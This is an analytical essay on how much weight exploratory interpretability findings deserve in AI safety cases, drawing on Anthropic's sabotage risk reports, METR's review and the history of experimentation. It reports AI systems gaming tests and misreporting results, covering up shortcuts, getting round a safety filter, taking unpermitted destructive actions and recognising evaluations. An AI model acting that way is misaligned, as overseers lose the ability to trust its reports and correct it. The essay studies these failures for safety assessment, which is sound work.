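# What standing exploratory interpretability findings should have in AI safety arguments

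## What are exploratory interpretability findings, and what is a safety case?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers have written safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft and cars for decades, and AI developers have recently begun to write them for language models. Some of the evidence in these newer safety cases comes from exploratory interpretability, in which researchers examine the inside of a model without a stated hypothesis to test. How strongly such findings can support a safety case depends on what the tools measure and what standard the evidence must meet.

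The word "mechanistic" can mislead because people use it in different ways. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) found four uses. The strictest covers only work that uncovers causal mechanisms, the second covers any description of a model's internals, and the other two have more to do with research communities than with methods. The second use is the relevant one here because exploratory work begins with inspecting a model's internals and often ends there.

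### Reading a model's internals

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every token the model computes a long list of numbers at each of its layers, and that list is the *activation* for that layer and token. In a transformer, the architecture behind ChatGPT and Claude, the layers work by addition. If $h_\ell$ stands for the activation after layer $\ell$, then

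$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell,$$

where $a_\ell$ is the output of the layer's attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, and $m_\ell$ is the output of a block (the MLP) that transforms information at a single token. The sum matters because it lets a researcher take an activation apart into contributions from individual components, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, explain in their survey of the field.

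In a hypothetical case, a company runs a coding agent, a language model that edits programs on its own. A user asks it to repair a program until all twelve tests pass. Ten pass, but the agent rewrites the other two so that they cannot fail, then reports that all twelve pass. An investigator gets the transcript and wants to know whether the agent was hiding something or had merely misread the task.

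Single numbers in the activation are little help, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers look for *features* instead: directions or patterns in activations that they take to stand for a concept. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a network that supplies candidates. It learns a large dictionary of directions $d_1, d_2, \dots$ and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them,

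$$h \approx \hat h = \sum_i z_i d_i,$$

with most of the strengths $z_i$ at zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the strengths, $\|h-\hat h\|_2^2 + \lambda\sum_i |z_i|$, and a larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer features active. Nothing in this training attaches words to the directions. A person, or another language model, reads the passages on which a feature is strongest and writes a label for it. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, warn that this kind of labelling often produces plausible explanations even for directions that somebody picked arbitrarily.

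The investigator opens the list of features that fire (have a strength above zero) at the token where the agent begins its report. The list includes features for software tests and for finishing a task, as well as one labeled "concealing a mistake", which nobody had been looking for.

This finding has at least two possible explanations. The feature may be part of what made the agent write a false report. Or it may respond to concealment as a topic, in which case it would activate on any transcript containing doctored tests, no matter who doctored them. Sharkey and colleagues expect that it may be hard to distinguish features that recognise deception from mechanisms that cause it. Barez and colleagues' definition requires a feature's activation both to predict the concept and to be causally relevant to it. The investigator has not yet shown causal relevance, so the feature is only a candidate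 under that definition.

To build a *probe*, an investigator picks a concept, collects examples with and without it, and trains a simple classifier to tell them apart from the model's activations alone. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment on "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. The experimenters took the difference between activations on "yes" and "no" answers to a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous. This gave a single direction that separated triggered from untriggered inputs with a score above 99%, where guessing would score 50%. A probe can find only concepts that somebody has already thought to look for. It also shows only that information is present in the activations, not that the model uses it.

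A *circuit* is a set of connected components said to carry out a particular computation. Researchers usually find one by replacing a component's activation with the activation from a different input and measuring how much the output changes. An *attribution graph* is a circuit diagram for a single prompt. To draw one, researchers swap the model's MLP blocks for an approximation built from sparse features, then calculate how strongly each active feature affects each later one, down to the token the model produces. For the suspicious transcript, the graph might show an arrow from "concealing a mistake" to the word "pass". But the arrow describes the approximation, and may capture only part of what the model does. Barez and colleagues estimate that even circuits that pass causal checks typically explain only 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour.

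*Steering* means changing activations while the model runs, usually by adding a multiple of some direction $v$, so that $h$ becomes $h + \alpha v$. The investigator could subtract the concealment direction, run the task again, and see whether the agent now admits that it rewrote the tests. If it consistently does, the direction influences the behaviour. This causal evidence does not yet explain the behaviour, because steering may disturb several features at once or work through a pathway the model does not normally use.

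### The parts of a safety case

According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the UK nuclear industry formally adopted the safety case in 1965, and other industries, from healthcare to high-rise building, adopted it later. Among AI developers, Anthropic committed to making an "affirmative case" for future models above a certain capability threshold. Such a case must identify the most immediate risks from a model that pursues misaligned goals and explain how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) discusses an early attempt at a safety case, the company's pilot report on sabotage risk from its model Claude Opus 4.

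*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) defines the parts of a safety case. A *claim* is a statement about the system, its users or its surroundings. *Evidence* is data that bears on a claim. An *argument* is the inference from evidence to a claim, or from some claims to another. A *defeater* is a reason to doubt a claim, or to doubt that the evidence supports it.

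Their worked example is a claim that the developer can detect a new type of cyberattack and take the model offline within seven days. The support includes a successful test of the emergency shutdown protocol and a side-claim that the test resembled real conditions. A defeater is the objection that staff will not follow the protocol under pressure. This objection doesn't dispute the test result, but it makes the result much weaker evidence of what would happen in a real emergency.

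A miniature case for the coding agent could look like this:

1. Claim: the agent does not conceal failed work from its users.
2. Behavioural evidence: on 500 tasks containing a test that no honest repair could pass, the agent reported the failure every time.
3. Interpretability evidence: investigators read the features active during those 500 reports and found none that stood for concealment.

Line 3 is an exploratory finding if the investigators had not decided beforehand which features would count as representing concealment, or how strongly one would have to fire. To get from line 3 to line 1, a reader also has to accept an unstated assumption that an agent which concealed its failures would show it in features that the SAE has learned and that the investigators would recognise from their labels. Safety engineers care about such gaps. Feakins and colleagues criticise an earlier AI safety-case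 template for resting a claim about novel cyberattacks directly on evidence, with no argument in between. They also object, in a criticism that applies to line 3 too, that AI safety cases tend to call a system safe because the developer cannot find anything wrong with it at release, whereas an engineer would point to decisions made throughout its design.

Barrett and colleagues sort defeaters by which part of an argument they challenge. A rebutting defeater is evidence against the claim itself. The transcript with the doctored tests would be one if it came from this agent. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the quality of the evidence. For example, the feature labels may be based on a handful of passages, and half the labels may be wrong. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the claim follows from the evidence, even if the evidence is sound. Perhaps the dictionary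 has no feature for concealment, or the agent conceals things using features with innocent labels. Barez and colleagues imagine a safety team that overlooks this last possibility. The team examines the 1,000 features that look most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds none that drives deception, and concludes that the model has become safer, while features with harmless descriptions cause the harm.

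A weak line can substantially lower confidence in the whole case. Barrett and colleagues calculated that for a fragment with seven necessary, independent components, 95% confidence in the whole requires 99.3% confidence in each part (0.993 multiplied by itself seven times is about 0.95). They note that the required confidence might be lower when separate lines of argument support the same claim. So it matters whether line 3 is a second, independent reason to believe line 1 or a step the case needs.

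### Three meanings of "exploratory"

People use the word for three conditions, and a piece of research can meet one without meeting the others.

Work is *hypothesis-free* when the investigator fixed no hypothesis in advance. Barez and colleagues use "exploratory discovery" to mean finding out which features exist, rather than whether a particular one does. In their view, researchers designed SAEs for this setting. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) uses "exploratory" in a related sense, for ten research questions without an established answer, such as how a model represents sarcastic intent.

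Work is *theory-free* when no general theory tells the investigator what to expect. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as still largely qualitative, relying more on human judgement than on simple governing laws. The field even lacks a satisfactory formal definition of a feature, as Sharkey and colleagues admit. In this sense, nearly all interpretability work is exploratory, including a probe test with a pass mark set months in advance.

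Work is *data-dependent* when the investigator chooses the analysis after seeing the data. The investigator of the coding agent might look at layer 20, then layer 30, then average over the whole report, and write up whichever analysis shows the concealment feature most clearly. Circuit research has a legitimate form of this, in which researchers guess what a component does, test the guess with an experiment, revise it, and repeat until they are satisfied. Sharkey and colleagues observe that papers rarely show this process and present only the final description.

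An investigator can work without a hypothesis and without adjusting the analysis to fit the data, for example by running a fixed script that prints the fifty strongest features and then reading the list. Another investigator might start with a hypothesis, predicting that the concealment feature will fire, but then seriously distort the analysis by dropping the transcripts where it did not.

From here on, "exploratory" has a strict version of the hypothesis-free sense. A finding is exploratory if the investigator reached it by looking through a model's internals without first fixing what would count as a result. It is still exploratory if the investigator started with a vague suspicion that the agent was misbehaving, because almost any odd feature would fit that suspicion. A confirmatory test, by contrast, has its prediction, data and decision rule all fixed before anyone sees the result.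 If the investigator then drops the awkward transcripts, the result is a spoiled confirmatory test, not an exploratory finding. Data-dependence is a separate fault, but it often occurs in exploration because an investigator with no hypothesis has little to keep the data from shaping the analysis.

### What a finding can do in a safety case

Suppose the feature "concealing a mistake" has fired and nobody has tested anything yet. The investigator can treat this as a lead, a finding that justifies further investigation but not yet belief, and run the agent on fifty similar tasks. If the label turns out to be wrong, the company has lost some time. Interpretability researchers are fairly comfortable with this use. Barez and colleagues list hypothesis generation and early triage as appropriate uses of probes, and evaluating a model's alignment or safety based on probe results as an inappropriate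 one.

A reviewer could also use the finding as a defeater for line 1 or line 3. It has to be credible enough that the developer must answer it, but it need not prove that the agent conceals anything. A crude tool may be enough for this. Sharkey and colleagues argue that a method which flags both the recognition of deception and its causes can still help evaluators catch the causes. False alarms do more harm here than when a finding is used as a lead, because an unanswered defeater can hold up a release.

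Support for a claim is different again. Barrett and colleagues point out that high confidence in a claim may owe little to the latest piece of evidence, because confidence was high already. One measure of what the evidence $E$ adds to the claim $C$ is therefore the change it makes,

$$P(C \mid E) - P(C).$$

To illustrate line 3 with invented numbers, suppose reviewers are 90% sure after line 2 that the agent is honest, and that a search for concealment features would find nothing in 95% of honest agents. If the search would also find nothing in 80% of agents that do conceal failures, an empty result raises the reviewers' confidence from 90% to about 91%. If it would find nothing in only 10% of them, confidence rises to almost 99%. The investigators would report the same result in both cases, but the likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more probable the finding is if the claim is true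 than if it is false, is about 1.2 in the first case and 9.5 in the second. An exploratory search does not by itself provide the figures needed to calculate this ratio.

The question is whether an exploratory finding can count as evidence for a claim in a safety case without a confirmatory test, or whether it can only prompt further investigation and raise doubts. Sharkey and colleagues come close to the second view. They hold that a description of a component is a hypothesis until somebody validates it, and they complain that researchers in the field have commonly presented hypotheses as conclusions. People could still disagree about what counts as validation, and about whether an untested hypothesis deserves some credence if it comes from a method with a good record.

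## What do published safety arguments use exploratory findings for?

In February 2026 Anthropic published its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, a safety argument with a section headed "Exploratory interpretability investigations". In the report's sense, a model commits sabotage if it has access to an organisation's systems and uses that access, on its own initiative, in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic concludes that the risk is "very low but not negligible".

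### The argument about Claude Opus 4.6

Most of the argument concerns what Anthropic calls dangerous coherent misaligned goals. A model with such a goal would pursue it across many kinds of ordinary work and try to keep people from discovering it. Anthropic makes three claims against this possibility:

1. Claim 1: a model that the company trains with its current standard methods is relatively unlikely to have such goals.
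2. Claim 2: the company's alignment assessment, a large collection of tests and investigations, found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.
3. Claim 3: Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from an assessment of this kind.

Anthropic does not think any one of these is enough. A fourth claim, that the model has limited ability to carry out long plans or to reason without writing its reasoning down, supports the case for the company's safeguards.

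Claim 2 is that a search found no such goals, which is a reason for confidence only if Claim 3 is also true and the search would probably have found them if they existed.

Interpretability is part of the evidence for all three claims. The main support for Claim 1 is that earlier Claude models were in wide use without showing the warning signs Anthropic would have expected if they had been pursuing such goals. A model could in principle avoid showing signs for many months, but Anthropic thinks this very unlikely for current models and is "further reassured" by its limited white-box work (work on a model's internals) on models like Claude Opus 4.5. For Claim 2, interpretability is one of four sources of evidence, along with simulated scenarios, monitoring of pilot use and external testing. The exploratory section is one of seven parts of the argument for Claim 3.

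In that section, which is a single paragraph, Anthropic reports that interpretability researchers spent several person-weeks on open-ended investigation, partly by hand and partly with semi-automated agents. It lists no findings there and refers the reader to three parts of its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, the much longer document that describes the model's testing before release. Those parts cover case studies of odd behaviour, such as unexpected language switching and misreported tool results; experiments that suppress evaluation awareness (a model's internal recognition that it is being tested); and "model diffing" (comparing the internals of different models).

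Anthropic thinks it "likely, though not certain" that an investigation like this would have exposed a coherent misaligned goal in Opus 4.6 if the model had one that was active across many different contexts. It does not expect the investigation to catch misalignment that appears only in contexts the researchers did not study.

This is a claim about sensitivity, the probability of finding a problem that is there. Anthropic deserves some credit for stating it openly and limiting it to one kind of misalignment, but gives no figure for that probability and reports no trial of this kind of search. The nearest evidence comes from exercises with model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train or instruct to have a known fault. In the only exercise where Anthropic worked hard to make the fault difficult to find, human investigators found and explained it in a version of Claude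 Haiku 3.5, using some of the methods that Anthropic later applied to Opus 4.6. An automated audit of behaviour caught seven out of ten faults in versions of Claude Sonnet 3.5, and it rated four subtly misaligned versions of Sonnet 4 as worse than their normal counterparts. A person working with an automated agent identified all three saboteurs among five Sonnet 4.5 models.

Most of these results are about behavioural methods, and all come from models weaker than Opus 4.6. They don't show how often several person-weeks of examining activations would find a goal that was there. So "likely" is the judgement of the people who know the tools best, and though it may be a good one, outsiders have little to check it against.

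Anthropic does not say how much its argument depends on the exploratory work. It opens its case for Claim 3 by conceding that it does not understand its models' internal states well enough to determine whether the claim is true by studying the model alone. It compares this to neuroscience, which cannot yet rule out deception in a person. It therefore looks for several kinds of evidence that support the same conclusion. On this reading, the exploratory search is additional evidence, and Claim 3 would be somewhat weaker without it but still supported.

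Steering is more central to the argument. Anthropic calls evaluation awareness the biggest challenge for its alignment assessments, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. It therefore ran most of the evaluations it relied on both with and without steering vectors meant to suppress that recognition. If the vectors do not work as Anthropic thinks, it loses one of its checks on whether recognising a test changes the model's behaviour.

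Anthropic sets out eight pathways by which sabotage could lead to catastrophe, and its overall conclusion depends most on the alignment assessment for three of them. For those three, it rates the model's lack of inclination to do harm as a strong mitigating factor, but rates monitoring as weak for two and moderate for the other. Doubts about Claim 3 therefore matter most for these pathways.

### METR's review

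METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed two drafts of the argument and had access to an unredacted version. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the revised draft of March 3. METR agreed with Claims 1 and 2, and that the overall risk is very low but not negligible. Its verdict on Claim 3 was "uncertain", and it found that the evidence did not convincingly add up to strong support.

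It is consistent to accept Claim 2 and doubt Claim 3. METR accepted that the assessment had found nothing. Its main disagreement with Anthropic was about sensitivity, meaning whether the assessment would have found something if there were something to find.

METR's first reason was that it expected models to be able to recognise simulated scenarios as artificial. Good behaviour in those scenarios is then uninformative unless someone measures how often models recognise them and how this affects their behaviour. The second reason was that METR knew of misbehaviour the assessment had not caught. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, against five for Opus 4.5, although the set-up and the checks for cheating differed between the two. These failures were not severe, but METR argued that an assessment that misses mild misbehaviour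 may be missing other things, some of them worse. It judged that this weakened the case on the three pathways where Anthropic relies most on the model's good inclinations.

METR's public review hardly mentions interpretability. The word appears when METR quotes Claim 2, and METR raises no issue with the exploratory section. This should not count as an endorsement, because METR's doubts about Claim 3 apply to the evidence as a whole, and it may have thought the interpretability work mattered too little to the argument to be worth a separate objection. The review contains no outside opinion on whether "likely, though not certain" is right.

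Some of METR's complaints still apply to exploratory work. METR noted that Anthropic never specified what kind or frequency of misbehaviour would imply dangerous goals. Without such a threshold, there is no agreement on what a search would have to find to count as a positive result. METR classed this as a minor issue, but it looks more serious for the interpretability evidence, because researchers have much less experience of what a dangerous goal would look like in activations than in behaviour. METR also recommended that Anthropic reserve some assessment techniques and bar anyone from tuning against them, so that the results would reflect general alignment rather than the success of particular fixes.

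The review has limits. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, and METR rephrased one minor issue at the company's request. After Anthropic revised the draft, METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. On its website, METR (2026) recommends its review of the earlier draft, because that review addresses the argument as METR first received it. Both reviews include the disagreement about sensitivity.

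METR also wrote that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Its confidence therefore rested partly on evidence that could not have existed before release.

### From no internal evidence to a little

In its pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) argued that the model was unlikely to have dangerous goals that were stable across interactions. The company based this on well over a dozen behavioural evaluations and red-teaming techniques, hundreds of hours of human interaction with the model, monitoring, and two model-organism exercises. It wrote that it had not used interpretability or other tools for examining internals "in any significant way".

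*Summary and comments on Anthropic’s pilot sabotage risk*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, praised the pilot as something close to the first safety case from a model developer, but noted that it contained no white-box methods. The author argued that examining how a model performs is a powerful approach until models are clever enough to fool the tests, and described making a safety case for the models of the time as "playing on easy mode".

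Anthropic largely agreed. It expected internals-based tools to offer "firmer assurances" against models that deliberately undermine their evaluations. In discussing whether Opus 4 might be concealing its abilities, it said it would have wanted to rely more on internal evidence if it had not already deployed similar models. Anthropic therefore planned to use interpretability where good behaviour proves little and there is no experience with similar models, even though it did not yet have much interpretability evidence to offer.

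The Opus 4.6 argument is a modest step compared with that hope. The search took a few person-weeks and nobody has measured its sensitivity, so it does not obviously make the assurance firmer. Deliberate concealment is also the hardest case for the search because the model might hide its goal in features that look harmless, as Barez and colleagues suggested.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave only selected partners access. Earlier internal versions had sometimes taken reckless shortcuts on difficult tasks and, in rare cases, had tried to cover them up. To help explain this misbehaviour, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) includes a long section on the model's internals. The tools include an SAE, steering, and an "activation verbalizer", a version of the model that Anthropic trained to describe a single activation in words. Anthropic warns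 that the verbalizer may invent details, but regards its descriptions as "solid evidence" when they repeatedly mention the same concept.

The least ambitious use was sorting transcripts during training. Anthropic selected features for concepts it had listed beforehand, including deception and distress, and added some that investigators had noticed along the way. It flagged a transcript when a feature's peak activation reached the 99th percentile of a reference set. Claude then grouped the flagged transcripts and removed groups where the feature had fired for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading about deception. Researchers read the most worrying of the remaining transcripts.

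If ordinary training transcripts resemble the reference set, a threshold like this flags about one in a hundred of them for each feature, whether or not anything is wrong. A flag is therefore only a reason to read the transcript, but doing so can reveal a real problem. In one case, a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" fired as the model emptied some files instead of deleting them. Because of a bug in the training scenario, the model had no tool for deleting files. Anthropic accepted the solution as valid but worried that rewarding it might teach the model to ignore restrictions. Readers don't need to trust the label to use this finding, because they can see in the transcript that the tool is missing.

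Anthropic went further in studying destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. It cut real transcripts off just before the destructive step, had the model continue each one repeatedly, and measured how often the model took that step. It then steered the model with many candidate directions. Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Steering towards frustration, paranoia, or traits like "cautious" and "analytical" had the opposite effect. Without steering, the positive emotion directions were also more active before destructive actions than before harmless steps in similar sessions.

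This is much better evidence than a label, because changing the activations changed the behaviour and the same pattern appeared without steering. But the directions came from a search through many candidates, which is a reason to repeat the experiment on new transcripts.

Other steering results are a reason not to read much into a feature's label. In one transcript, a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active while the model searched for login credentials it was not supposed to have. When Anthropic amplified the feature, the model tended to call the task unsafe and refuse. When Anthropic suppressed it, the model also searched less, because it used ordinary means to do the task. In some other settings, moderate steering increased the bad behaviour and strong steering prevented it. A safety reviewer who sees one of these features active therefore cannot tell from its label whether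 it is encouraging or discouraging the behaviour. Anthropic suggests that such features represent both the transgression and a negative judgement of it.

### Inferences without a causal test

In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic concluded that early versions of the model "were aware their actions were deceptive", even where their written output left this ambiguous. The evidence came from two transcripts in which these versions covered up what they had done. In one, the model accidentally found the answer to a problem after being told not to read the records that held it. It submitted the answer anyway and widened its stated margin of error so that the result would not look suspicious. Features associated with concealment and strategic manipulation were active in these episodes. Anthropic reports no causal test of its conclusion.

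The behaviour is bad whether or not the model was aware of what it was doing. The features are supposed to show that it was aware, but they may only have responded to concealment as a topic, since the model had reasoned in writing about how tight a margin would look plausible. Comparing the episode with transcripts in which the model only reads about someone else's cover-up would help separate the two explanations. Anthropic used a roughly similar filter when it sorted training transcripts, but it reports no such comparison for the cover-ups.

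The tools also sometimes gave conflicting readings. In another episode, a safety filter blocked the model from writing a dangerous setting into a script, and the model planned a way round the block. Features for policy violation and secrecy were active, but the verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model regarded its workaround as legitimate. Anthropic explains the conflict by saying that the features tracked the model getting round a check, not a judgement that this was wrong. That is plausible, but if the descriptions had mentioned guilt, the same features would presumably have counted as confirmation, so the episode is a weak test of the interpretation.

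Anthropic's treatment of missing features raises a similar problem, because it differed between two episodes. In the episode with the accidental answer, no concerning features were active when the model wrote the search that exposed it. Anthropic took this as a sign that the exposure was "genuinely accidental". In the other episode, the model deleted a test file and reported success without mentioning this. The verbalizer's descriptions referred to a grader on about 10% of the tokens, though the model never mentioned grading in its text. The SAE showed no feature for awareness of a grader, but this time Anthropic suspected a limitation of the SAE, perhaps that it was too small to have learned the feature.

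Each of these readings is reasonable by itself, but together they leave a reader unsure what a missing feature means, because Anthropic did not set a rule beforehand for when to treat a feature's absence as evidence. The company does state that it did not test whether the model's unspoken reasoning about graders affected its output.

The grader episodes are still useful without a causal test. Developers often check on a model by reading its written reasoning, and these transcripts give reason to doubt any claim that such reading catches everything relevant. They are not enough to establish what the model was "thinking", or that it would have behaved better without a grader in mind.

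### Measuring evaluation awareness

METR had asked for evidence on how often models recognise tests and what effect this has. The Mythos Preview card provides some evidence on both questions. This is the most carefully controlled use of internal evidence to support confidence in an assessment.

To estimate how often it happened, Anthropic applied the verbalizer at the start of each of the model's turns in its automated behavioural audits, after removing scenarios that openly mentioned testing. A grader then checked the descriptions for signs that the model thought it was being evaluated. About 83% of turns showed no sign, 9.4% were ambiguous, and 7.6% showed awareness, mostly without any mention of it in the model's text. When Anthropic ran the same check on 465 transcripts of ordinary coding work inside the company as a control, only seven of about 2,700 turns, roughly 0.3%, showed unspoken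 awareness. The method therefore does not report awareness indiscriminately, although Anthropic cautions that false readings may be more common in high-stakes conversations than in routine coding. A separate probe for evaluation awareness was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer.

To measure the effect, Anthropic steered an early version of the model away from three directions related to being tested or watched. It also steered with random directions, derived from pairs of innocuous sentences, to check whether any disturbance would change behaviour. Suppressing the test-related directions led to moderate increases in misbehaviour, mainly in cooperation with people trying to misuse the model. Deception rose only slightly, and no transcript scored above four out of ten for it. Even when steered, the model misbehaved less than unsteered Opus 4.6.

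From this Anthropic infers that it has a "reasonably comprehensive understanding" of how the model behaves in unusual situations, partly because unspoken awareness is rare enough. The rate depends heavily on the unit counted. Unspoken awareness appeared in 7.6% of turns, about 29% of the separate conversations within audits, and a majority of whole audits, though Anthropic thinks the last figure may partly reflect "debrief" conversations that discuss the test openly. Anthropic's summary cites the 29% figure, but a critic could as easily cite the majority. Nothing suggests bad faith, but anyone claiming that a rate is low enough should choose the limit and the unit before seeing the results.

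The steering results are stronger evidence because they bear directly on whether the model would have behaved worse if it had not recognised the test. Their weakness is the assumption that the three directions captured most of that recognition. If the model could also recognise the test in a way the directions did not capture, the experiment would understate how much recognition affected its behaviour.

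### What reached the safety argument

On the same day as the card, Anthropic published a separate safety argument for the model, the *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). Unlike the Opus 4.6 argument two months before, it has no heading for exploratory interpretability. In the part on experience with earlier models, Anthropic repeats that it is "further reassured" by a limited amount of white-box investigation. It also says that it gives experience with earlier models less weight than before, because the jump in capability from Opus 4.6 was larger than the jumps between previous releases.

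The pilot report said that Anthropic would want to rely more on internal evidence in this situation. The Mythos Preview card does contain more of it, but the passage on earlier models uses interpretability to support the argument from experience, even as that argument weakens. The reassurance in that passage is no more specific than it was in February.

The update's main inference has the same form as Claim 3 for Opus 4.6. A blog post from the AI safety group Redwood Research cited Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos Preview has no "unknown propensities" that would make it riskier. According to the post, this conclusion depends mainly on the premise that the assessment would probably have detected coherent misalignment in the model. Its author thought that whether the premise holds makes little practical difference for now, because models at this level seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe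 anyway.

Before letting staff use Mythos Preview widely as an agent, Anthropic held a 24-hour review in which alignment, interpretability and security teams ran about a dozen checks. The review recommended going ahead, but it missed the most concerning behaviours, which came to light only later through monitored use inside the company. This is discouraging evidence about reliability, although a one-day check is a much weaker search than several person-weeks of investigation, and the behaviours were reckless shortcuts, not hidden goals.

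Evidence from public use will not always be available. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes two internal models from the company's August 2026 risk report. One is somewhat more capable than the later Claude Mythos 5 and is for internal use only. Nobody can cite weeks of uneventful public deployment for such a model, as METR did for Opus 4.6, so a safety argument has to rely more on evidence from inside the company.

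In these documents, Anthropic tested internal evidence most thoroughly when explaining misbehaviour it already knew about. It did much less to test the evidence it used for reassurance about goals that nobody had observed, with the work on evaluation awareness as the main exception. The table sorts the uses by whether a finding serves as a lead, casts doubt on some other claim or piece of evidence, or supports a claim.

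| Internal evidence | Source | Use | Control or causal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features that flag training transcripts | Anthropic, Mythos Preview card | Lead | Reference set; no causal test of the flags |
| Unspoken reasoning about graders | Anthropic, Mythos Preview card | Doubt about relying on written reasoning | No causal test |
| Concealment features during cover-ups | Anthropic, Mythos Preview card | Support for a claim that the model was aware of deceiving | None reported |
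| Emotion and persona directions before destructive actions | Anthropic, Mythos Preview card | Support for an explanation of known misbehaviour | Steering, and comparison with harmless steps |
| Rate and effect of evaluation awareness | Anthropic, Mythos Preview card | Support for trusting the behavioural tests | Ordinary transcripts, steering, random directions |
| Several person-weeks of open-ended search | Anthropic, Opus 4.6 risk report | Support for Claim 3 | No measured sensitivity for the search |
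| Limited white-box work on earlier models | Anthropic, Opus 4.6 risk report; Anthropic, Mythos Preview update | Support for the argument from experience | None given in the argument |

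## Can an experiment that tests no stated hypothesis justify a claim?

Anthropic's researchers spent several person-weeks looking inside Opus 4.6 without a stated hypothesis, and the company counts their search in favour of a claim. This is a mistake on a traditional view in the philosophy of science, which separates the context of discovery, in which scientists come up with ideas by any means, from the context of justification, in which they test them. On this view, only testing bears on whether an idea is true, so an experiment without a hypothesis belongs to discovery and can't justify a claim, though it may be very useful.

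Feest and Devezer, in *Toward a More Accurate Notion of Exploratory Research (And Why it Matters)*, think this view explains much of the appeal of dividing research into exploratory and confirmatory kinds. They add that philosophers of science have long agreed that the distinction is problematic but disagree about why. Part of the case against it comes from historians and philosophers who closely studied experiments that tested no theory.

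### Experimenting without a theory

Friedrich Steinle and Richard Burian each introduced the term "exploratory experimentation" in 1997. Steinle (1997), in *Entering New Fields*, described experiments from periods in which scientists had no theory of what they were studying, and sometimes no settled concepts for describing it. These scientists could not derive a prediction, but Steinle argued that they still worked systematically. They varied many conditions, looked for rules that stayed stable as the conditions changed, and looked for a way to represent the results that let them state those rules. Scientists running a theory-driven experiment, by contrast, have specific expectations about the possible outcomes.

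Burian's example was Jean Brachet, a biologist who tried to find out where nucleic acids are in the cell and how their distribution changes as an organism develops. Beauchemin and Staley, in *The epistemological significance of exploratory experimentation*, stress how much of this work was cross-checking. Brachet's group located the same substance with several techniques, some new and some established, until they were reasonably confident that the result was not an artefact of one technique. They could then track where the substance was over time without having settled what it did.

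*Challenging Established Concepts* (Steinle 2002) opens with a remark by the biologist Ludwik Fleck that the newer a field is, the less well defined its experiments are. Interpretability looks like such a field, since it still has no agreed definition of a feature. Fleck's remark explains why interpretability researchers explore so much, but not how far to believe their results. A case where the outcome is known can help with that question.

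### Ampère's needles

In July 1820 the Danish physicist Hans Christian Ørsted announced that a wire joining the two ends of a battery turns a nearby compass needle. Assis and Chaib quote his description in *Ampère's Electrodynamics*. When he stretched the wire horizontally above the needle and parallel to it, the end of the needle nearest the battery's negative side swung to the west. It turned about 45 degrees when the wire was three-quarters of an inch away. When he put the wire below the needle, the same end swung to the east.

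Physicists found this baffling because the wire and the needle lie in one vertical plane, and nothing in the arrangement seemed to favour either side of it. An ordinary attraction or repulsion would have kept the needle in the plane. Steinle (2016), in *Research Practice, Experiment, and Concept Formation*, recounts that researchers across Europe easily repeated the effect but could barely describe it. They often needed half a page to say where the battery, the wire and the experimenter stood, and the description then applied only to that set-up. According to Blondel and Benseghir (2017), Ørsted's contemporaries did not at first interpret the result as a magnetic effect of an electric current, as textbooks now do.

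André-Marie Ampère, a Paris mathematics professor new to electricity, took up the problem that September. His *Memoir Presented to the Royal Academy of Sciences, October 2, 1820* describes laying a magnetised needle on the battery itself. The needle kept its usual direction while the battery's ends were unconnected, turned at once when he joined them with a wire, and went back when he broke the connection. Joining the ends removes most of the electrical "tension" (roughly, the voltage) between them, so the tension could not have turned the needle. Ampère attributed the turning to what flows round a closed circuit, which he called the electric current.

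He then changed the arrangement in several ways. He placed one needle on the battery and another near the wire. They turned to opposite sides when the second needle was above the wire, and to the same side when it was below. He chose a battery whose zinc and copper plates were soldered together across a whole face, so that nobody could object that the needle was responding to a metal strip between the plates. He reports that a needle turned only slightly when pure water was part of the circuit, and further after he added nitric acid, which makes water conduct better. At the suggestion of the mathematician Laplace, he tried a needle far from the battery, on a very long wire, and it turned too.

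One rule covers all these cases. If you lie facing the needle, with the current running from your feet to your head, the north-pointing end always turns to your left. In Ørsted's first arrangement, the current runs north above the needle, so you lie face down with your head to the north, and your left is west. If the wire is below the needle, you lie on your back and your left is east. The same rule works on top of the battery, where the current runs in the opposite direction to that in the wire. Ampère could not have set out to test this rule in advance, because stating it requires the idea that a single current, with a direction, runs through both the wire and the battery.

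He also hung one wire so that it could swing towards or away from a second, fixed wire. The wires attracted each other when their currents ran in the same direction and repelled each other when the currents ran in opposite directions. This happened in a vacuum as well as in air, and stopped as soon as he opened the circuit.

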